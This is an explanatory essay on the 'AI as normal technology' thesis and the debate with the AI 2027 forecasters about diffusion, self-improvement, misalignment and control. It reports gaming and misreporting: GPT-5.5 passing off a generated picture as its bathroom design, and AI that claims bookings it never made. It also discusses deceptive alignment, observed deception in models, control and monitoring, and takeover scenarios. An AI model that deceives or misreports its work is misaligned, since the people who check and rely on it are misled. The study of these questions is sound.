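In a stronger argument, Narayanan divided a software engineer's work into three layers. The engineer *decides* what to build by talking to customers and writing a specification, *executes* it by coding and debugging, and *delivers* it by testing, integrating, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. He argued that AI was compressing only the middle layer, which he put at "maybe one-third" of the work.

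Suppose a feature takes 30 hours, ten for each of three layers. If coding becomes instant, the feature still takes 20 hours, so the engineer produces only 1.5 times as much. This is the weak-link problem in a single job, and the table gives other cases.

| What AI changes | Deciding | Coding | Delivering | Total hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | ×1 |
| Coding is ten times faster | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | ×1.43 |
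| Coding is instant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | ×1.5 |
| Coding is instant, but planning and checking grow | 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 | ×1.25 |
| Coding is instant and the rest takes half the time | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | ×3 |
| Coding is instant and AI does nine tenths of the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ×15 |

The fourth row reflects Narayanan's view that the outer layers are, if anything, expanding. If a company's engineers became 1.5 times as productive, it would need a third fewer of them to produce the same amount of software, but all of them to produce 50% more.

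The last two rows contain the reply from those who describe AI as a workforce. They never claimed that the drop-in worker would only write code. Aschenbrenner's version reads shared documents, messages colleagues and makes its own plans, so agents may come to do the other two thirds as well. Clark said Claude was already writing many of the documents in which people at Anthropic reason about strategy. In a research experiment, one person set the initial directions and nine agents did the investigating.

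Narayanan expects the outer layers to take longer to automate because AI is much better at tasks with a checkable result. Developers can run tests on a program, but they have no equivalent test for whether a customer needs it. He also thinks somebody has to understand the code well enough to be accountable for it. That requirement is partly a choice about risk, and a company under pressure from competitors may release code that no employee has read.

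Such a company would probably want AI to check AI's work. When the Center for AI Safety added a critic agent, the quality of freelance projects improved. The Center also built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. But the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A checker had to open the model to notice the substitution.

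## The normal-technology thesis of April 2025

When Narayanan claimed that faster coding would leave most of an engineer's work in place, he was applying to one job an argument he and Kapoor had already made about the whole economy. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presented "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it.

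All three depend on rejecting *technological determinism*, the belief that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor particularly reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future. They think people and institutions shape that future by how they build, use and regulate AI. The prediction therefore depends partly on whether people follow the prescription. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that human choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This makes the prediction hard to test, because a failure might only mean that people chose badly.

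Narayanan and Kapoor presented the essay as a worldview and did not try to answer every objection. It describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities, for a world in which AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025. They do not claim to know what comes after that. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

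### Four stages and what slows them

Kapoor's short forecast, *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation*, had already used political scientist Jeffrey Ding's point that a general-purpose technology affects the economy only once many sectors adopt it. The April 2025 essay develops this point into an account of separate stages, and Narayanan's World Bank slides give the measures and main obstacles for those stages.

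| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | Products are less reliable than they are capable, and improve through use |
| Early adoption | Surveys of users | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms have to change |

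The number of papers on AI was doubling in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that ideas were advancing as quickly. Researchers had neglected neural networks for decades, and one network design, the transformer, had since dominated for most of a decade. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Their case does not depend on this point, because they argue that the effects of AI would come slowly even if progress in methods could be sped up without limit.

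Better methods make some applications easier to build. Narayanan and Kapoor describe computing as a *ladder of generality*, on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. With machine learning, for example, a programmer collects examples instead of writing out the logic of each task. A system on the top rung could do everything without anyone having to develop applications. The ladder describes methods, although Jotwell's reviewer took it as a metaphor for the slow spread of AI through society.

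Large language models have brought translation close to that point. The game-playing program AlphaZero started with little more than a description of chess and learned to beat any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the technology. This took more than two decades because companies couldn't let cars learn from millions of crashes and had to limit how far they expanded each round of testing.

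The same problem holds back agents that book travel or answer customers. Their mistakes do less harm than a car crash, but still too much for a company to let them learn freely by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor call the difference between what a system can do at its best and what it does dependably the *capability-reliability gap*. An agent that gets each step of a ten-step booking right 95% of the time will complete the whole booking correctly only about 60% of the time. A preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, described in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), found that agents' reliability had stayed relatively flat while their performance accelerated. The researchers tentatively suggested that this was why agents had affected the economy only gradually.

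Each organisation may also have to go through its own learning loop. Much of what employees know is not written down, and firms may be unwilling or legally unable to share sensitive data with an AI company. To add to human knowledge, AI would probably need experiments on people or institutions, from drug trials to changes in economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers expand such experiments rapidly. Amodei listed similar constraints but expected AI to find ways around many of them, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat the social harm that experiments could cause as a hard limit.

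"AI as Normal Technology" also discusses the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. It accepts this for methods but denies that it has ever been close to true of products. A social media feed runs on increasingly general models, but people still had to write the rest of the system, which can be around a million lines of code. This example was soon out of date, since by early 2026 some people at Anthropic were leaving the coding to Claude.

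### Why a high test score predicts little

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was very little evidence that it could practise law, because the exam rewards recalling and applying memorised information, which language models do well. This is a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures what its designers want to measure. Checking whether a program has sorted legal requests by area of law is easy. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to evaluate because a filing has no single right answer.

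Forecasts can have the same problem. On the prediction site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An employer could not learn from a correct forecast of those results whether AI could replace anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to evaluate AI by giving professionals the product and measuring how much it helps them in realistic work. They report that such studies usually find modest benefits, and that AI assists people more than it replaces them. They listed copywriters and translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, where he said translators' employment had stayed roughly stable.

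### High-stakes decisions and everyday habits

In an earlier paper, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will suffer abuse. Most used decades-old statistical techniques and a small set of handpicked variables. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, because developers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave once people depend on it.

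Their main example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often struggle to recognise in time. Epic Systems, a software company whose customers include 56% of American hospitals and health systems, built the tool. Karandeep Singh and his colleagues tested it on real patients and found it much less accurate than claimed, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

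One of the sepsis-prediction model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so this input predicted sepsis very well in old records but was useless as an early warning. Later research supported this explanation. When the model had only data from before patients received treatment or tests, it did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

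The case is good evidence that complex models can fail in ways their developers' tests miss. It is weaker evidence that institutions wait for safer models, since hospitals were already using this tool. Narayanan and Kapoor argue elsewhere in the essay that chance limits how well anyone can predict social outcomes. If they are right, hospitals and courts may also have kept the old techniques because complex models offered little improvement.

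Even where mistakes are less dangerous, people change their habits slowly. A widely reported study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it only now and then, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. The personal computer had reached only 20% of adults after three years. But a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and its owners may have used it for longer, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI adoption may have been much slower by some measures.

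In the last stage, organisations and laws adapt. Here the essay relies on David's history of factory electrification, but it leaves out the wait for cheap power from utilities, a part of the delay that AI users don't face.

The obstacles at the four stages are reasons to expect delay, but they do not show that it will last decades. Narayanan and Kapoor base that estimate on the history of electricity, computers and the internet. They explicitly assume that AI is similar enough to these technologies for the usual patterns to apply, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". They therefore treat slow diffusion as the default, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects faster change.

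Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that automation could reach much of the economy all at once. Once a machine can do a task, the task's price and value tend to fall, and people turn to work that machines can't yet do, some of which may be new. So if artificial general intelligence means a system that can do all economically valuable tasks, the tasks it must be able to do keep changing. By this reasoning, AI could one day do all the work people did in 2025 without making human labour unnecessary.

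### Power in place of intelligence

Writers who expect superintelligence often place animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, with the machines far above the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a way to measure it on one scale. They think the analysis should focus on *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

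Modern people are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. The essay therefore treats human ability as something that grows with each new tool, including AI. On this view, the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people who have its help.

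This is true almost by definition in one respect, because a person with an AI system can always accept its answer. But a person who always does so contributes nothing. Chess has reached that point, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a player working with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. Their case therefore depends on how much important work is like chess.

Narayanan and Kapoor think very little real work is like chess, which rewards long, fast sequences of calculation. Where a real task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. Narayanan's World Bank slides separate limits of computation, as in chess, from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster calculation does not remove the last two. For example, a medical researcher who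 lacks a trial's results cannot get them by thinking longer.

The essay offers two predictions that could test this view:

- **Forecasting.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and use simple automated tools.
- **Persuasion.** AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

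The claims about forecasting and persuasion both rest on *irreducible error*, the part of an outcome that no forecaster or persuader can foresee or control. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know in advance, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. The best possible forecaster will back the candidate and be wrong in three out of ten such elections, and a faster forecaster will do no better. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit.

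Narayanan and Kapoor specified in their second prediction that people would be persuaded to act against their own self-interest because they found existing tests of persuasion misleading. They cite a study of dangerous capabilities in AI models, in which some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI system. In other tests, the AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. Neither kind of test shows that AI could persuade anyone to do something dangerous.

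Narayanan and Kapoor put no number on "meaningfully" and admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in an argument or poorly calibrated probabilities. Five months later, they explained that the limit on forecasting can move, since better polls make elections easier to predict, and that AI may improve the skills of the people it competes with. These qualifications make the prediction more reasonable but harder to score, because a success by a team that consults a powerful language model could count as a win for people using a tool or for the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* saw no reason why the limit should lie at the level people have reached.

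### Work becomes supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They describe the feared loss of control as a chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power lets them escape human control. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on *alignment*, making sure the system would use its power as people want. Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the chain earlier, by limiting how much power capable systems acquire.

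Requiring a person to approve every action an AI system takes gives up much of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving everything without looking, or a competitor with fewer checks wins the business. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to use methods that fall between full human approval and leaving safety decisions to the AI. Many of these methods are borrowed from engineering and computer security.

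Much of this control would be human work, so they predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this to the change brought by the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs before it were manual, while factory workers now spend much of their time programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Specification can be a large job, as companies find when they outsource software and have to write down exactly what they want.

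Automating the best-known part of a job can still leave much of the work to people. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who also inspect and repair the vehicle, secure the load, keep food cold, guard valuable goods, handle paperwork and talk to customers. She expects these duties to be much harder to automate than highway driving. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's prediction, according to Prospect.

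In his slides, Narayanan compared the likely result with that of the internet, which came to mediate most knowledge work over a few decades. It decimated some professions and helped people in most others, but had only small effects on productivity. He summarised the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same."

People would still be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from start to finish, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would make AI harder to understand and control. They expect market forces, supported by regulation, to keep people involved, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable.

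### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents and want regulation to fill the gaps. Relying on the market in this way is safest when the company that causes an accident also pays for it.

Competition can weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Companies in American meatpacking, mining, steamboats and aviation all cut corners on safety when others bore the cost, and regulation that made them bear it ended the race. For AI, the essay compares four developers of self-driving cars:

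| Developer | Approach to safety | What happened by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary openness | Led the others in safety |
| Cruise | More aggressive, with worse results | Lost its licence and was due to close |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive, with accusations of using customers as testers | Faced lawsuits and regulators' scrutiny |

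Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results. But four companies are a small sample, and in this industry crashes are visible and quickly traced to the maker, and regulators can revoke a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a counterexample. Companies there compete to make their recommendation algorithms more engaging, the harm is hard to attribute, and neither the market nor regulators have done enough about it. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

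Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race each other on AI, because a country that lets companies deploy unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, did not lead to an arms race, and fear of local accidents held it back in many countries. The comparison covers only civilian uses, since the essay excludes military AI.

*Misuse* is intentionally harmful use, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a model's refusals to prevent it. A criminal who sends fraudulent emails may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and then write a persuasive message. A marketing department might make the same requests, and the model has no information about how the message will be used. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences at the point of attack, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and training for employees.

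The essay uses *misalignment* to mean that AI acts against the intent of its developer or user, though nobody means harm. In the standard illustration, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an organisation would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before it controlled anything important.

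This works well against a machine that is too literal, because the machine's fault shows early, but less well against *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves well during testing and turns harmful once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an important engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, since they can examine the inside of the system, use other AI to detect deception and keep safeguards outside the system. In the guide, they added that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", a judgement they had qualified by September 2026.

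*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it considers, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. They were uncertain only because their measurements were imprecise, and further observation resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that research cannot foresee. A speculative risk may still turn out to be real, so the label is a better reason for more research than for reassurance.

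Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, risks short of catastrophe matter far more than catastrophic ones. The lesser risks include entrenched discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance, heavy job losses in particular occupations and the decline of the free press. They come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, with its harsh working conditions and crowded cities.

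### The restatement of September 2025

After five months of debate, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to the claim that a long causal chain connects an increase in AI capability to its effect on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities along the chain to change the outcome. Many of the limits on an AI system also lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for instance, still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

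They called this a very weak claim, almost a tautology to people who already agree with it, and said that anyone who shares the causal picture accepts the thesis. Defined this way, the thesis has many supporters, but it no longer implies a timetable. Someone could agree that harm and benefit depend on deployment and still expect companies to deploy AI everywhere within five years. The forecast that deployment will take decades also requires that the outside limits on it are strong and that AI cannot help people remove them.

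Much of the guide concerns speed, under the motto "deployment is not diffusion". A widely shared chart showed that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than several well-known apps. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the comparison was unfair because Facebook and Instagram become useful only once a user's friends have joined, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users. They also thought two months was too short for people to have begun changing how they work.

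They read a survey of American doctors in the same way. A majority reported using AI, but this included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor later changed their minds about why AI seems to be spreading so fast. They first attributed the impression to a bias that makes any current upheaval feel larger than past ones, but they came to think it had a real cause. People who bought a home computer in the 1990s had usually watched prices fall for years and tried the internet at work or at a friend's house. A new AI feature is available to everyone at once, so people have to decide right away whether to use it, even if most decide not to.

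Interest in the essay surged after August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor did not count the disappointment as support for their forecast. The forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving, so a single new model, weak or strong, is not evidence either way. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted better measurement of the present, and planned to use their test of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, to give early warning when agents reach the abilities needed for large effects in particular fields.

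When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045 when pressed, because they think detailed scenarios make sense only to people who share the forecasters' worldview. The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get a probability or a date for transformative AI from them. Their refusal is consistent with their distrust of such probabilities, but a forecast of "decades" without dates will take a long time to disprove.

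Recursive self-improvement gets little space in either text. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over more of AI research gradually, but did not think this would produce superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome obstacles outside the system. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems achieved self-improvement. If it was wrong, they expected their whole worldview to fail, because its parts support one another. The footnote matters because self-improvement would change little if every important obstacle were external. Some obstacles are external, such as a ban on experiments or a licensing law, but a sufficiently capable AI system might help to solve others, such as unwritten software, unreliable agents and badly planned reorganisations.

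## Objections to the normal-technology thesis and the replies, 2025 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents expect AI to improve itself in a way that could prove the thesis wrong. In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming, then its research, and during 2027 builds AI that surpasses people at every task. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material as a readable story. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for this, though their median dates were somewhat later, and they said events in that year might run up to five times faster or slower.

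The story in *AI 2027* depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time that experiments take. The multiplier at OpenBrain, the story's fictional company, is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By the middle of that year, agents do most of the company's research and the multiplier reaches 10. An important step on the way is the superhuman coder, which Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, described to Lawfare as a system that matches the best human programmer but is much faster and cheaper.

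Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, and more computing power accounts for the rest. If the supply of computing power grows at its old pace, a multiplier of 3 doubles overall progress, and a multiplier of 10 makes it five and a half times as fast. The forecasters did expect limits, but if ordinary research would reach diminishing returns after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach them after about 18 to 37 days.

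Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor for the group in the summer of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's essay on "profoundly abnormal" technology.

### Whose caution sets the pace?

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption came from hospitals and courts. Alexander thought these were the wrong places to look, because the most aggressive adopters determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool had to hold meetings, sign a large contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants ChatGPT to look for mistakes in a treatment plan can just ask it. Alexander, a doctor himself, said that he and a growing number of his colleagues did this. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement.

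He also described how the owners of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, released an update without proper testing in July 2025. For hours Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse. The owners briefly took it down, then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. The episode fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations that organisations will try AI on minor tasks before trusting it and that markets will punish products that people control poorly.

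Narayanan and Kapoor replied that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous occupations. They considered it reasonable to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, since an unreliable system can still catch errors. They argued that malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation would keep doctors from handing over the decision itself.

Alexander did not think hours of use measured importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. He suspected this had happened with President Trump's tariffs of April 2025, though the government denied it. He is right that brief use can have large consequences. But a doctor who checks a plan with ChatGPT may see no more patients than before, so Alexander's examples are better evidence that AI is quickly gaining influence than that it is raising output.

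His forecast depends on only a few kinds of adopter: the AI laboratories, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. Laboratories understand the product and face little regulation, so they can put each new model to work on developing the next. This removes most of the usual delays in AI research, where *AI 2027* depends on fast adoption. Clark's account of Anthropic partly supports this, since the company had to reorganise around its agents but did so within months. As evidence of adoption in government, Alexander cited a survey in which 51% of public employees used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in July 2025, over a year earlier than in the scenario.

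Narayanan and Kapoor answered the point about laboratories by denying that automated research would lead to superintelligence. Their essay had excluded military AI, and their guide did not address the point about armies. Alexander thinks the exclusion matters for civilian AI too, because American forces depend on models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, which gives the government a reason not to restrain those companies.

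### Learning from fewer mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the slow development of self-driving cars as evidence that the consequences of mistakes limit how fast AI can learn. Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He attributed the difference to *data efficiency*, or how much a learner learns from each example, and saw no reason why AI should not become at least as data-efficient as people.

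Suppose an agent needs 10,000 botched bookings before it can reliably arrange travel. No travel company would accept that many. If data efficiency improved a thousandfold, the agent would need only ten, which many companies might accept. The safety limit would still exist, but it would delay the product very little. Alexander would extend the argument to knowledge of society, since ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a better learner might learn something useful from them.

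A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted the comparison with teenagers. New riders steer correctly without knowing how they do it, so he thought that evolution had probably supplied much of the skill and that lessons only teach riders to apply it to a motorcycle. If he is right, a teenager's twenty hours of driving come at the end of a very long training process. AI might get an equivalent head start from its earlier training, but the teenager's example doesn't prove that it will.

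Narayanan and Kapoor have not directly answered the argument about data efficiency, and they still maintain that very general AI will need feedback from real use. Their case is stronger for knowledge nobody has yet than for skills people already have. A more efficient learner could manage with a smaller drug trial, but somebody would still have to give patients the drug and wait for the results.

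### Does "superintelligence" mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence. Alexander replied by citing a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. Size is also hard to define, since a long, thin snake is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. Even so, a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would be bad at predicting what either would do.

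The comparison keeps the word meaningful, because a large enough gap would be obvious on any reasonable measure, but it doesn't show that such a gap is possible in a particular task. For forecasting, Alexander relied on history. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasting around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts. Better ways of combining many people's forecasts followed. Someone asked in 1980 to name the human limit would have named professional pundits and been wrong. Alexander conceded in a footnote that the true limit might be exactly where people are now, and said he thought only that Narayanan and Kapoor had given little evidence for it.

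In a May 2026 critique, the blogger oliviahelens added examples from outside forecasting. People predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%, and AI was producing proofs for problems that mathematicians had worked on for years. She argued that neither task depends mainly on speed, so chess is not the only field in which the best human performance fell short of what was possible. AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on data, but it did far more with those data than people had.

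She also doubted that people working with AI would keep up with AI working alone. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, and until at least 2017 he maintained that such teams beat the best computers playing alone. She estimated that the human partner had been useless since about 2013, which suggests that experts can defend a partnership for years after it has stopped helping.

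### Can AI remove the obstacles outside itself?

Alexander called recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and was surprised to find it a side issue in the 2025 essay. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would take over research gradually, but argued that gradual change can still be steep, like the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away.

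Narayanan and Kapoor relied on their argument about obstacles outside the system. They also thought that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement and that more basic research problems remained than they had realised. They added that in law and science, making work easier may intensify competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce filings faster, each may file more, and the court would work no faster.

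Alexander expects AI's owners to overcome a licensing law by using AI to influence the people who make it, for example by persuading a bureaucracy to cut red tape. He does not expect AI to overcome the law by improving its own design. How well persuasion works depends on whether AI can become much more persuasive than a trained lobbyist, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. The dispute over self-improvement therefore depends partly on their prediction about persuasion, though a superhuman system might also help by drafting regulations or finding a cheaper test of safety.

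The same difference determines how much each side trusts *control*, meaning monitoring and other safeguards around a system whose aims may be bad. Alexander accepts control for AI that is close to human level, and in *AI 2027* a mediocre control system gives people enough time to survive. For more capable AI he borrowed a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, in which good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Intelligence agencies use computer security, but they also worry about whether their own staff are enemy spies. Alexander thinks AI companies will likewise have to worry about whether their own AIs are misaligned, because the owner of a network has no defence if the AI protecting it is misaligned.

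### Acting before the evidence is in

Alexander also rejected the category of speculative risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor had used to separate catastrophic misalignment from dangers such as nuclear war. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Oliviahelens thought the uncertainty about AI was more like the uncertainty about nuclear war than about the asteroid in the original comparison, because it depends on how people will deploy and attack billions of systems, which can't be learned from a single measurement.

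Even if the category made sense, Alexander thought it dangerous to give such risks less priority. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided people thinking about the new coronavirus into "growthers", who projected the growth in infections forward, and "base-raters", who pointed out that most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The base-raters' reasoning is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating slow change as the default. Alexander acknowledged that other scares had come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and one pandemic chosen in hindsight cannot show that growthers are usually right. He concluded only that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety.

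He made a similar complaint about time. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say when a world of normal AI would give way to something else, so he guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they meant 50 to 100 years. He argued that even a crisis that distant would justify preparation, because people who now struggle with climate change or antibiotic-resistant bacteria wish that somebody had acted decades earlier.

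### Why the two sides talked past each other

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They did not doubt his good faith, but they thought he had mistaken what the disagreement was about, and that they would misunderstand him in turn if they replied in detail. Their main example was forecasting. Alexander had argued that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasts, so people are unlikely to have reached the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think biology sets human ability, and they asked whether he thought they were claiming that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They see the improvement in forecasting since 1980 as confirming that people grow more capable with better tools, while Alexander sees it as refuting the idea of a human limit.

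They attributed the confusion to *worldviews*, sets of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another. They thought combining parts of the two worldviews risked inconsistency. They suggested that the normal-technology view might already offer the moderation some readers wanted, because it compares AI to electricity and its expectations about work are at the bolder end of economists' predictions.

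This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same guide, where they say that a reader can coherently accept their economic case and reject their case on safety. By their own account, someone who expects AI to spread slowly but doubts that people can control it holds a consistent middle position.

### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who attended, drafted an account of their shared views. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the normal-technology essay, and three of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, but not Alexander) revised the draft until it represented their views. *Common Ground between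 AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) was published on 12 November.

The agreement depends on defining *strong AGI* as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that before strong AGI, AI will broadly be a normal technology. They expected that people whose tasks AI takes over will probably find other tasks, and that industries will hand over work slowly. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* group added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before that point.

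Kapoor and colleagues expected AI systems to match human experts soon on most existing benchmarks, and possibly by 2027 or 2028 on all the benchmarks that leading companies cited. They also thought AI in 2029 might still fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and might then claim to have booked it. They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* group agreed to this "only barely". Within the group, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, each two to four years later than in April.

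The next table sets out where they parted.

| Question | The *AI 2027* group | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
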